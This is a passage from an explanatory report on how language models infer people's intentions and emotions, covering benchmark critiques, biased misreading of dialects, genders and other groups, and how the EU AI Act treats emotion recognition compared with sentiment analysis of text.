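A bad outcome can also make an action look more deliberate. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman starts a profitable programme while saying that he doesn't care how it affects the environment. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally if it suffers, but not that he helped it intentionally if it benefits. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found the same asymmetry in language models, and fine-tuning strengthened it in every model tested. For comparison, people's average ratings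 of intention were 7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones. A model could therefore assume that someone who reports fraud has good motives, and still conclude that a manager who cut costs meant to harm the employee who lost a project.

### What intention benchmarks measure

In the tests above, either the author supplies the correct answer or there isn't one. Newer benchmarks for language models determine the correct answer in other ways, which affects what a high score means.

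*Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from others. In the extended task, called attributional natural language inference, a model first chooses the intention that best explains what others have said and then draws conclusions from it. The paper tests this with a six-player word game. Five players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a related one, such as "apple". Nobody is told who the spy is, including the spy. Each player describes their word in a sentence, and then everyone votes to eliminate a suspect. The spy wins if they survive until two players remain or if the votes keep ending in ties.

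Three kinds of player, all built on language models such as GPT-4o, competed in a tournament. The basic player went straight from the descriptions to a decision and won 9.58% of its games as a spy. The second kind first inferred the other players' roles and won 13.75%. The third also used a theorem prover to check its logic and won 17.08%.

The deal of the cards determines the correct answer, so it is certain, as labels for real people's motives rarely are. But what the benchmark calls an intention is a role that the game assigns. The rules also forbid lying, one of the main reasons real purposes are hard to infer.

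The win rates are also less informative than they seem. If the players eliminated someone at random each round, the spy would survive a third of the time ($\frac{5}{6} \times \frac{4}{5} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{3}$), and all three kinds of spy did worse than that. With thirty games for each pairing and model, the percentages correspond to 23, 33 and 41 wins in 240 games, and the gap between the last two could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven because basic spies faced only the two more sophisticated kinds of player, while spies with the theorem prover faced the two simpler kinds. The "Attributional Score" rewards players for descriptions that resemble the majority's word and the other players' descriptions. It measures how well a player blends in, which is only indirect evidence that the player has understood anyone else.

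Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *DialToM*, used real conversations, in which counsellors spoke with clients, helpers supported people in distress, and one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. In the first task, a model reads part of a conversation and picks the best of four descriptions of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the second, it sees only a list of these mental states, without the conversation, and picks the continuation that fits them best. Guessing would give 25% on either task. These are some of the results for the emotional support conversations:

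| Reader | Naming the mental state | Choosing the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 24% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 80% |

Across all the conversations, GPT-5 answered 96% of the questions about intention correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Nobody asked the speakers what they had intended. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong answers, and paid verifiers checked that each correct answer was the only right one. A high score shows that a model agrees with GPT-4o's interpretation as the verifiers approved it, so the models' large apparent advantage over people may not reflect a better ability to infer intentions. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that models may also pick up on traces of GPT-4o's style.

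The human score is a doubtful measure of ability, because the untrained readers did no better than guessing even though the verifiers agreed closely about the same kind of question. The researchers suggest that the readers' concentration wavered during long sessions.

The second task comes closer to testing whether a model can use what it knows about someone's intentions. Most models scored below chance, which means the wrong answers misled them. When the researchers replaced the wrong answers with continuations from unrelated conversations, scores rose by 44 to 83 points, so the models had relied heavily on matching topics. A professional counsellor answered all 20 sample questions correctly, and a second expert got 16 right. But the verifiers had agreed much less about this task, and the researchers discarded almost half of the questions the verifiers checked. The remaining questions are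 clearer than most moments in a real conversation, where several continuations could fit the same intention.

### Interpreting someone who isn't there

People often ask language models to interpret someone else's words. Suppose a user pastes a message from their manager, "Let's go over the report at nine tomorrow. Bring your notes," and asks what she meant. The user adds that the manager has disliked them ever since they complained about their workload. The message makes clear that she wants to discuss the report at nine and that the user should bring their notes. But the user is really asking why she wants to meet, and the message is poor evidence of that. She could be planning to criticise the report, help with it or prepare for a call from a client.

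The user's account leaves out much of the context that would help explain the manager's message. The manager may be replying to a request for feedback, or she may write to everyone this way. The claim that she dislikes the user is itself an attribution that she might dispute, so a model that treats it as fact is accepting one side's conclusion as evidence.

Users also choose which messages to show. Suppose that one manager in ten is hostile, that hostile managers write curtly in 40% of their messages, and that other managers do so in 4%. If a message picked at random is curt, the chance that its sender is hostile rises from 10% to 53%. But a worried user looks for a curt message. Over fifty independent messages, even a manager who isn't hostile has an 87% chance of writing at least one ($1 - 0.96^{50}$), and a hostile manager is almost certain to. If the user searches all fifty and pastes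 a curt one, the chance that the manager is hostile rises only from 10% to 11%. The model receives the same words in both cases, with no indication of how the user chose them.

*What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined how language models interpret ambiguous situations in early romantic relationships, between teachers and students, at work and between friends. The models overwhelmingly settled on one interpretation, even though the situations supported several. They sometimes adopted the user's framing but at other times replaced it with a different story, stated just as confidently, so agreeing with users is only part of the problem. They also gave advice that made sense only if one interpretation was true, or hedged but still led to a single conclusion. Different models confidently gave contradictory interpretations of the same situation.

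Cautious wording may have less effect than it appears to. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026), a study of how models interpret ambiguous behaviour, scores an explanation as negative if it mentions distress, resentment or hostility, even as a possibility. "She had another appointment" counts as neutral, while "She felt overwhelmed" counts as negative. This scoring is sensible because a worried user who reads that their manager "may be annoyed" has a new worry, despite the "may".

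The grudge experiment suggests another way a user's account could sway a model. Gemma almost never inferred malice until a single sentence gave a reason for it. Wu and Shi did not study disputes, and their story stated the grudge as fact, but users who feel wronged often supply the same kind of sentence. If a model also treats their description as fact, it will lose its charitable default in the conversations where the absent person most needs it. If two colleagues each described the same quarrel to the model, it could tell both of them that the other acted out of spite.

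The charitable default can also mislead. A partner who writes "Where are you? Who are you with?" once may be worried or may be trying to control someone's movements, but the same message every hour for months is much stronger evidence of control. The user knows whether there is such a pattern and would have to tell the model about it.

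## Whose words are misread

A model that infers emotions and intentions will sometimes be wrong, and it may be wrong about some people more than others. Reading more of a person's messages tends to correct random errors, but not systematic ones, where the model misreads a certain kind of writer the same way every time.

Suppose a company uses a model to flag angry employees. Group A writes in a dialect that the model handles well, and group B writes in one that it doesn't. In both groups, 10% of people are angry, and the model finds 80% of them:

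| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 100 |
| Angry and flagged | 80 of 100 | 8 of 10 |
| Not angry but flagged | 45 of 900 (5%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 71% |

Although the model is right about 91% of all employees, 27 of the 35 people it flags in group B aren't angry. If the same false-anger rates apply to single messages, fifty messages from a calm employee will produce two or three flags on average in group A and fifteen in group B. A manager who waits for more evidence will therefore become more certain that the calm employee in group B is angry.

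Comparing the groups' accuracy exposes the problem here, but it wouldn't always. Suppose instead that half the people in each group were angry, and that the model detected 80% of the angry people in group B but only 55% in group A, with the same false-anger rates as before. It would be right about 75% of the people in both groups, yet a calm person in group B would still be six times as likely to be labeled angry as one in group A.

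### Anger in African American English

African American English has a consistent grammar, such as the use of "be" for habitual actions in "I be out every Friday". Not all Black Americans use it, and some other people do. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion models on tweets sent from the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014. They scored 2.7 million tweets by how many features of the dialect each contained, then collected emotion labels for 875, about half of them heavy in the dialect. For those tweets, they treated only the labels from African American annotators who spoke the dialect as correct.

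SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, wrongly found anger in 25% of the other tweets that weren't angry and in 60% of the dialect-heavy ones. GPT-4o mini made this mistake less often overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high for dialect-heavy tweets. It also missed joy four times as often in them. Yet the models' average scores across emotions barely changed:

| Model | Average precision, all tweets | Average precision, dialect-heavy | Average recall, all tweets | Average recall, dialect-heavy | False-anger rate, dialect-heavy relative to other tweets |
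|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 2.8 times |
| SpanEmo | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 2.3 times |

The averages obscure the problem partly because the errors offset one another. In dialect-heavy tweets, the models falsely detected anger more often and joy less often.

Profanity explains some of the mistaken labels of anger. In "I divorced his ass", the last two words mean little more than "him". Dorn and colleagues measured how strongly features like profanity predicted each annotator's labels, and found that profanity influenced the African American annotators less than it influenced the models and the annotators from outside the community. The African American annotators marked more of most emotions, including anger, than the outside annotators did, but relied less on swearing to decide which tweets were angry.

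In neighbourhoods with more African American residents, the models also predicted more anger (a median correlation of 0.27). Most of those tweets had no human labels, so this correlation could reflect the models' errors, real differences in what people wrote, or both. The false-anger rates are better evidence, although only three people labelled the dialect-heavy tweets, and a single person labelled about a quarter of them. Those labels also record perceived emotion, since nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets what they felt. The models are small or old by current standards, so the size of the gap in newer ones is uncertain.

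### Men's and women's emotions

A model can also treat people differently because it knows their gender. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told five models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel in response to an event. They used 7,586 short event descriptions from a survey in which people in 37 countries described times they had felt a particular emotion.

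For the same events, the models together attributed anger to men 13,173 times and to women 7,042 times. They attributed sadness to women 10,635 times and to men 6,886 times. For the event "a serious argument with a dear person", a version of Llama 2 answered "anger" when answering as a man and "sadness" when answering as a woman. The person who reported the event was a woman who had felt angry.

To test whether such differences reflected real experience, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared one model's answers with the respondents' own labels. When answering as a man, the model identified 93% of the events that respondents had labeled "anger", but only 51% of its "anger" answers were right. When answering as a woman, it identified 98% of the events labeled "sadness", but only 46% of its "sadness" answers were right. The model overused the emotion stereotypically associated with each gender.

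Newer models show much less of this in a different test. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 captions describing people in photographs, swapped the gender in each, and asked six models which of 26 emotions the person felt. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no significant differences between men and women. GPT-4o mini and Mistral each showed a significant difference on one emotion, and Llama 3.3 on two.

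The researchers interpret these four differences as bias, but they made 155 comparisons, and about eight would be significant by chance even if no model were biased. The results also don't prove that the models ignore gender, because the test compares totals and would miss changes to individual answers that cancel out. TinyLlama also chose about twelve emotions for each caption, which left little room for a difference to appear. Since the models described someone else and could choose several emotions, the improvement since 2024 may come partly from the task.

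*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where people tag each post with their mood. Without being told the writer's gender, word lists, trained classifiers and nine open language models all made more errors on men's posts than on women's. These errors included labelling a negative mood as positive and an emotional post as neutral. The researchers registered their plan for the word lists and classifiers in advance, but not for the language models.

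An error like this can look like a change in mood. If a system misses a share $e$ of women's emotional posts and $e + \Delta$ of men's, then even when both groups feel an emotion equally often, it will detect more of it among women, by the proportion

$$\hat{k} = \frac{1 - e}{1 - (e + \Delta)} - 1$$

With $e = 0.30$ and $\Delta = 0.07$, the women appear 11% more emotional. If a forum's members changed from all men to all women, the forum would appear 11% sadder even if the women were no sadder than the men. In the TalkLife data, the figure exceeded 10% for almost half the combinations of model and mood. It averaged 15.5% for loneliness and 3.8% for annoyance, so the models detected annoyance almost as well in men as in women but missed loneliness more often in men.

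### Languages and cultures

In 2023, language models mostly applied Western emotional norms to everyone. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT did this even when it answered in languages other than English.

Results on later benchmarks were still uneven. *CULEMO* (2025) has 400 questions in each of six languages, including Amharic, Hindi and Arabic. Predicting what someone would feel requires some knowledge of the culture, and models' performance varied with the language and the country. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) covers seven languages and 14 emotions. The models it tested favoured high-activation emotions over calmer or more subdued ones. Such a model might interpret quiet resignation as anger or alarm.

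*Tears or Cheers?* found that using a person's own language did not guarantee a culturally appropriate answer and sometimes made the answer worse. Someone who switches a chatbot to Hindi therefore can't assume that it will interpret feelings as Hindi speakers do. But these benchmarks, like tests of emotional intelligence, measure knowledge of typical reactions, not how well a model reads a particular person.

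### Second-language and autistic writers

The limited evidence on tone suggests that models misread people writing in a second language less often than native speakers, though one might expect the opposite. For *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024), 124 people wrote more than 12,000 prompts for ten tasks. In one task, models read food reviews and had to infer the rating each writer intended. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time for non-native speakers of English and 77% for native speakers. The other four models also did better with non-native speakers.

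About half of GPT-4o's misjudgments of non-native writers' reviews were too positive, so its errors had no clear direction. For native speakers who had learned English in Western countries, about 70% were too positive. Perhaps the native speakers used more understatement or polite praise, while second-language writers stated their opinions more plainly. The participants wrote food reviews, and most had excellent English, so GPT-4o might do worse with beginners writing about their feelings.

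In *Using Sentiment Analysis to Investigate Peer Feedback* (2025), feedback by non-native speakers scored 0.465 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.413 for feedback by native speakers. The non-native speakers may have been kinder, or the software may have overrated their wording. We can't tell which from the scores alone, without the students' own account of what they meant.

There is even less direct evidence about autistic writers. The closest is a video study, *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024), in which 81 people from the general population watched people describe emotional events and continuously rated how strongly the speaker felt. For happiness, the viewers' ratings correlated with the speakers' own at 0.78 when the speaker was autistic and 0.87 when the speaker was not. For sadness, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.91, and for anger and fear there was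 no significant difference.

This supports the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other, rather than autistic people simply lacking empathy. But the videos showed only two autistic and two non-autistic speakers, so the gaps could reflect how those four people happened to talk. Viewers could also see faces and hear voices, which a reader of text cannot do.

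Software sometimes treats autistic people's writing differently. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a tool that detects AI-written text. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% from general ones. The gap is small and the tool doesn't assess emotion, but the result shows that a classifier can respond to a group's style without any information about who the writers are.

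### How the errors arise

The first source of error is the people who label the data. If annotators from outside a community mistake its banter for anger, a model trained on their labels will learn to make the same mistake. A benchmark labelled by similar people will then count the model's mistakes as correct answers, which is why Smirnov and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks can hide bias. Dorn and colleagues found that the models they tested matched outside annotators' labels for anger, disgust and joy more closely than African American annotators' labels. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody traced the models' answers back to particular training labels.

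Labelling errors may not be the main reason models misread men's posts. In a separate dataset of 1,001 event descriptions, annotators who didn't know the writer's gender chose the wrong emotion in 27.8% of their labels for men and 23.6% for women. Smirnov and colleagues suspect that models pick up annotators' errors. But men may also put less evidence of their feelings into words, which would mislead both people and models. This explanation deserves at least as much weight, because the word lists had the same gap even though they don't learn from labelled posts.

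The mix of dialects in the training data can cause errors even if every label is right. Suppose that posts with a certain swear word are angry 60% of the time in the majority dialect and 15% of the time in a minority dialect. If 95% of the training posts with that word are in the majority dialect, a model that relies on the word alone will learn that about 58% are angry (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.15). That estimate is right on average across all the posts, but it overstates anger almost fourfold in the minority dialect. A better model would use the rest of the post to recognise the dialect, but it would have few examples of the minority dialect to learn from.

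Developers also train chatbots on people's preferences between possible answers. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) argues that this builds in the majority's idea of acceptable language and penalises neurodivergent ways of communicating. The paper is about how models write as autistic people, so it applies only indirectly to how models read autistic people's messages.

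Finally, the prompt can cause an error that the text alone would not. *Angry Men, Sad Women* kept the event descriptions the same and changed only the gender in the instructions.

### Telling the model who the author is

Models may misread people because they assume a typical writer, and telling them who wrote the text can help. In the study by Li and colleagues, annotators who resembled the writer did slightly better, and giving models the writer's demographics produced a small gain. In *CULEMO*, English prompts that named the country often worked better than prompts in the local language.

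But the same information can produce stereotypes, even if the model's estimates for each group are accurate. Suppose that after a family argument, 45% of men feel mainly angry and 40% mainly sad, while for women the figures are reversed. Without the person's gender, a model that has to name one emotion will be right 42.5% of the time, whichever of the two it picks. Given the gender, its best answer is "anger" for every man and "sadness" for every woman. Its accuracy rises to 45%, but it has turned a difference of five percentage points between the groups into a difference of a hundred.

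Real models' beliefs about groups may also be wrong. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) assigned nationalities to models and found that the models overgeneralised cultural norms. When asked about a big fight with parents, Gemma 2 answered "anger" when assigned to be American and "sadness" when assigned to be Zambian, though many Zambians would presumably be angry too.

Information about the author can affect much more than how a model infers emotion. When Reusens and colleagues told Claude 3 Sonnet that it was dealing with a non-native speaker, its accuracy on tasks with objective answers fell from 87% to 63%, partly because it sometimes replied in Spanish, French or Indonesian. The same thing happened when they falsely described native speakers as non-native. On the food reviews, the information made little difference to any model.

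In practice, a chatbot often has to guess who is writing. Asking GPT-4o to first guess whether the writer was a native speaker lowered its accuracy on the objective tasks from 94% to 85% for native speakers, and by a similar amount for everyone else. Telling a model to ignore group differences isn't dependable either. Herbert and colleagues added "Disregard any gender bias you have" to Mistral's prompt, with little effect. Showing Mistral a pair of examples in which a man and a woman felt the same emotions increased the number of significant gender differences from one to five. Training it on captions in both male and female versions left no significant differences, but it had only one to begin with.

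Training on a wider range of writing may help a little. Latimer, a model built on GPT-4o mini and trained further on oral histories and community publications, had a false-anger rate 2.6 times as high for dialect-heavy tweets, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o mini. Dorn and colleagues recommend getting labels from the community that wrote the texts, which would at least let developers see the errors they need to fix.

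Details about a person should usually be more useful than knowing which group they belong to. In *CAREBench*, models judged the strength of people's emotions better when they had information about how much control each person felt and whom that person held responsible. If the context shows that a colleague starts half their messages with "Fine", a model has less reason to infer anger from the word, whatever the colleague's gender or dialect.

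## Where the law separates sentiment analysis from emotion recognition

Suppose an employer's software labels the writer of "Fine. I'll redo the whole report myself tonight" as angry. In the European Union, whether the employer may use that software can depend on how it arrived at the label. The EU AI Act's ban on inferring employees' emotions probably doesn't apply if the software analysed the words, but it probably does if the software reached the same label from how fast and how hard the writer typed.

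The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, so it excludes sentiment analysis of written text, even when a company uses the result to decide how someone feels.

### The definition in the AI Act

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

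"Purpose" here means the use intended by the provider, the company that markets the system under its own name. A chatbot that could guess a speaker's mood is therefore not an emotion recognition system merely because a user might ask it to do so. But sales material counts as evidence of purpose. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, explains that a disclaimer forbidding high-risk uses won't help a provider whose marketing encourages them. The workplace ban is less clear, because a footnote in the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, suggests that the ability to infer emotions may alone be enough for the ban to apply when a company puts a system on the market.

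The same guidelines distinguish identifying an emotion from inferring one. A system identifies an emotion by matching a voice or face to a pattern that someone has programmed into it. Inferring includes deducing an emotion from patterns a machine-learning model finds in its data, as language models do. The definition of emotion recognition covers both, so the distinction makes little difference to whether a system meets it.

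The Act's Recital 18 lists eleven emotions, including anger, sadness, embarrassment and satisfaction, and the European Commission treats the list as open-ended. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count, so software that warns a tired driver is not emotion recognition. Software that only detects an obvious expression, such as a smile, a raised voice or a whisper, is also excluded. A broadcaster can use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, but this becomes emotion recognition if the software infers that a newsreader is happy.

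A company probably could not avoid the law by arguing that its software predicts only perceived emotion, not what the speaker feels. The guidelines also cover software that classifies someone as showing an angry "attitude", to stop companies from getting around the law by changing the vocabulary.

Some boundaries remain vague. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that signs of pain or fatigue can be mistaken for emotion, and that the 2025 guidelines don't say whether detecting a mood counts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) suggests that it does, since its examples include a smartwatch that monitors whether its wearer is sad, happy or bored, and cameras that watch a concert audience for an aggressive mood.

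For language models, the most important part of the definition is biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data resulting from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission gives voice, gait, eye movements, heartbeat and keystrokes as examples. Inferring an emotion from how someone types therefore uses biometric data, but inferring it from the typed text does not. According to the draft, this holds even for stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style. That exclusion isn't obvious, because a habit of starting messages with "Fine" looks like a behavioural characteristic, but the Commission's examples all involve the body, such as its movements, timing or electrical activity.

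The text example in both sets of guidelines is narrow. The system infers emotions to define the style or tone of an article, which is closer to sentiment than to a judgement about the author. But the Future of Privacy Forum reads the example as covering written text in general, and the reason for the exclusion applies to a private message as much as to an article. Handwriting may be an exception. The 2025 guidelines refer to "written" text and the 2026 draft to "typed" text, perhaps because the movement of a pen is itself a behavioural characteristic.

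### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) forbids companies to sell or use AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 justifies the ban partly by the scientific objections that Barrett and colleagues raised. It also refers to the imbalance of power at work and in education, where intrusive systems could lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups (text as published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm). An employee who thinks the software has misjudged them is in a weak position to object.

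The European Commission's broad interpretation of "workplace" includes online spaces and protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. A supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its staff look happy. An employer may not monitor the emotional tone of a team from voices and faces on video calls, even to prevent conflict.

Customers don't have this protection. A call centre may analyse callers' voices for anger, for example to help its agents cope, but it may not track the agents' emotions. Both voices are usually on the recording, so the company has to make sure its software analyses only the caller's. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* stresses that companies need safeguards against detecting workers' emotions in such cases.

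Under the guidelines, a call centre may use emotion recognition on its agents in one case, for their personal training, if the results never reach the people responsible for HR and can't affect assessment or promotion. An agent would probably find it hard to check that the employer keeps to these conditions.

In education, the same product can be legal or illegal depending on who chose it. Someone learning a language at home may use an app that recognises emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to detect cheating, as long as the software doesn't also infer that they are anxious. The European Commission also counts software that infers students' interest and attention as emotion recognition, though few psychologists would call these emotions.

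The exceptions are narrow. The Commission reads therapeutic use as covering medical devices with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. General monitoring of well-being or stress doesn't qualify, nor does a system for detecting burnout or depression among staff. Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop can't use the exception to prevent theft. Even a permitted system must be strictly necessary, and the employer may not reuse its data for anything else. An employer who wants to identify distressed staff in order to help them therefore often can't rely on the exceptions, at least if the software analyzes voices or faces.

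### What applies now

Emotion recognition outside the ban is legal under the Act, but it belongs to the high-risk class listed in Annex III, which brings requirements such as human oversight. Article 50(3) adds a duty to inform the people affected. The dates for these rules have diverged because the EU amended the Act in 2026:

| Rule | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace and education ban | 2 February 2025 | In force |
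| Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| High-risk requirements | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

The amending law is the Digital Omnibus on AI. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that it appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the high-risk requirements would have applied. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the requirements were delayed partly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready.

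Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* dates enforcement of the ban from August 2025, and a Commission report that Addleshaw Goddard summarises dates it from a year later, but both dates have passed. The maximum fine for failing to inform people is €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the percentages come to €140 million and €60 million.

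The duty to inform falls on the deployer, the organisation using the system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that this duty covers both live and later analysis, so a bank that runs its recorded calls through emotion software overnight has to tell its callers. People must be told by the time they are first exposed to the system. For example, a message before a video game starts can tell players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. Article 50(3) doesn't require the deployer to say why it is using the system, although data protection law does. Some law enforcement uses are exempt from the duty to inform.

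Nothing equivalent applies to text. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious, but Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell them that the chatbot is judging their mood from what they type.

Systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task are normally exempt from the high-risk class, but systems that profile people are not. The European Commission describes profiling as automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone using personal data. Software that judges whether a particular caller is angry does roughly that, so it will seldom be exempt.

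### Six test cases

Here is how the Act seems to treat some common uses. The third column assumes that the users are outside work and education.

| System | Used on employees or students | Used on customers or private users |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log scored for anger from its words | Outside the ban, on the Commission's reading | Not emotion recognition |
| Call scored from its transcript | Probably outside the ban | Probably not emotion recognition |
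| Same call scored from tone of voice | Banned | Allowed, but high-risk, and the company must inform callers |
| Emotion inferred from keystroke timing | Banned | Allowed, but high-risk, and the company must inform people |
| Voice assistant that adapts to mood | Banned if it infers emotions from the voice | Probably high-risk if the provider intends it to infer emotions |
| Meeting transcriber | Allowed if it only transcribes; banned if it infers emotions from voices | Allowed, but high-risk if it infers emotions from voices |

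The chat log is the clearest case of exempt text, but a system that analyses it may still be high-risk when the writers are employees. Annex III has a separate entry for systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, and Addleshaw Goddard's summary of that entry includes no requirement that the data be biometric. If an employer scores its agents' chats for anger and uses the scores in their appraisals, the system could count as high-risk under this entry. From December 2027, it would have to meet much the same requirements as software that analyses customers' voices.

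Transcripts are a harder case because speech recognition is technical processing of a voice, so someone could argue that its output is biometric data. The better view is that an ordinary transcript records what a person said and very little about how their body produced it. But many transcripts include more than words. If the software adds "(shouting)" or marks a four-second pause, and a language model uses those notes to conclude that the caller is furious, the inference is based partly on the voice. The Commission gives a raised voice as one example of an expression that falls under the rules once a system uses it to infer an emotion.

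The transcript defence is harder to use when a model takes in the recording directly. If a company gives such a model an agent's call and asks whether the agent sounds angry, the input is the voice, so the ban presumably applies. Audio models often ignore tone, but that probably wouldn't help the company, because it would struggle to prove that the model had ignored tone on a particular call.

A voice assistant might whisper back when someone whispers to it at night. This only requires detecting an obvious expression, so it probably isn't emotion recognition. If the assistant softens its voice because it has inferred that the user is upset, that probably is emotion recognition, even if the assistant never mentions the inference. In the European Commission's smartwatch example, it makes no difference that only the wearer sees the result. Under the draft, AI companions that chat in language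 aren't high-risk as such, but some could be if their providers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video calls. Google's "affective dialog" feature seems close to this description.

It is less clear who would have to inform the user of such an assistant. People who use a system privately are not deployers, so the duty falls on the company only if it counts as using the system under its own authority. That seems plausible if the assistant runs on the company's servers, but less so if it runs entirely on a device on the user's wrist.

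A product could easily cross the legal line. The meeting transcriber can legally record that Anna said "Fine, let's just do it your way". On the Commission's reading of the ban, it can also infer from these words that she was annoyed and say so in the summary for her manager. If an update lets the summary draw on her tone as well, using the transcriber at work becomes illegal, though the manager might not notice any change.

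### What the wording leaves open

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions. It doesn't use the term "emotion recognition system", which the Act defines elsewhere, or mention the intentions and biometric data included in that definition. The European Commission reads both into the article so that the ban matches the definition. On this reading, the ban also covers systems that infer intentions, but it applies only to inferences from biometric data.

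Suppose an employer analyses voices in meetings to predict who is planning to resign. A plan to resign is an intention, so the literal ban doesn't cover this, but the Commission's version does. The employer could cite Recital 44, which mentions both emotions and intentions when it describes the risks, but only people's "emotional state" when it describes what the law should prohibit. The legislators may have left intentions out deliberately, and a court might hesitate to add them to a rule that carries such large fines. The employer might still lose, because if such software works, it probably does so by detecting unhappiness.

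The missing reference to biometric data matters more for text. An employee whose emails are scored for anger could argue that the software infers her emotions at her workplace, which Article 5(1)(f) forbids. The Commission's reading is still probably right, because the recital attributes the danger to inferences based on biometric data. But *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The text exemption is therefore less secure for employees than for customers, because the definition that applies to customers itself requires biometric data, while for employees that requirement depends on how a court reads the ban.

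The Act's definition of biometric data also differs from the one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, the data must allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The AI Act omits this requirement, but according to the European Commission's *Recital 14* page, its term should still be interpreted in light of the GDPR's.

If a court carried over the identification requirement, a company could argue that a few measurements of pitch and loudness, averaged over a call, can't identify anyone and so aren't biometric data. Companies could then easily avoid much of the law on emotion recognition. The European Commission rejects this interpretation and says the Act deliberately covers biometric data used for purposes other than identification. Recital 14 gives the Commission's view some support, because it lists emotion recognition among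 the things biometric data can make possible.

### Should text be exempt?

The best argument for the exemption is that a model can't use language without inferring intentions, which the Act includes in its definition of emotion recognition. If legislators deleted the words about biometric data, a chatbot that understood "Can you open the file?" as a request would count as an emotion recognition system. No employer could then use it, because the Commission reads the ban as covering intentions too.

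The exemption also protects uses that few people would want to ban. A writing assistant that warns "this may sound angry" is commenting on a draft, usually to the person who wrote it. A company that sorts complaints by how negative they are may only want to answer the worst ones first. People also choose their words and can reread a message before sending it, but few can control the tremor in their voice or the rhythm of their typing, so analysing those can reveal something they didn't mean to share.

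Most of Recital 44's reasons also apply to text. A manager has the same power over an employee whichever data the software uses. The evidence on accuracy doesn't clearly justify treating text more lightly either. Models often misread what people write, and they misread some groups more than others. Words also sometimes reveal at least as much as the voice, as the MuSE recordings showed for valence.

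The exemption also lets employers avoid the prohibition. A call centre that may not score its agents' voices can transcribe the calls and score the transcripts, with the same consequences for the agents. Employees do choose their words, but usually to get work done, and someone who writes forty messages a day to colleagues can't realistically compose each one with a scoring program in mind.

The argument about requests rules out treating all text like voice data, but it doesn't justify exempting every use of text. A narrower rule could forbid employers and schools to score or record an individual's emotions from any kind of data, while leaving models free to work out what people are asking for. The literal wording of Article 5(1)(f) comes fairly close to this, since it mentions emotions but not intentions. Such a rule would need to define its purpose carefully, or it might cover a workplace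 chatbot that only gives a frustrated employee shorter answers. It should probably also allow anonymous averages across a large staff, because the evidence for them is better and the risk to any one person is smaller.

According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission reported in May 2026 that it was too early to amend the list of banned practices, but that it would monitor proposals to broaden the ban on emotion recognition.

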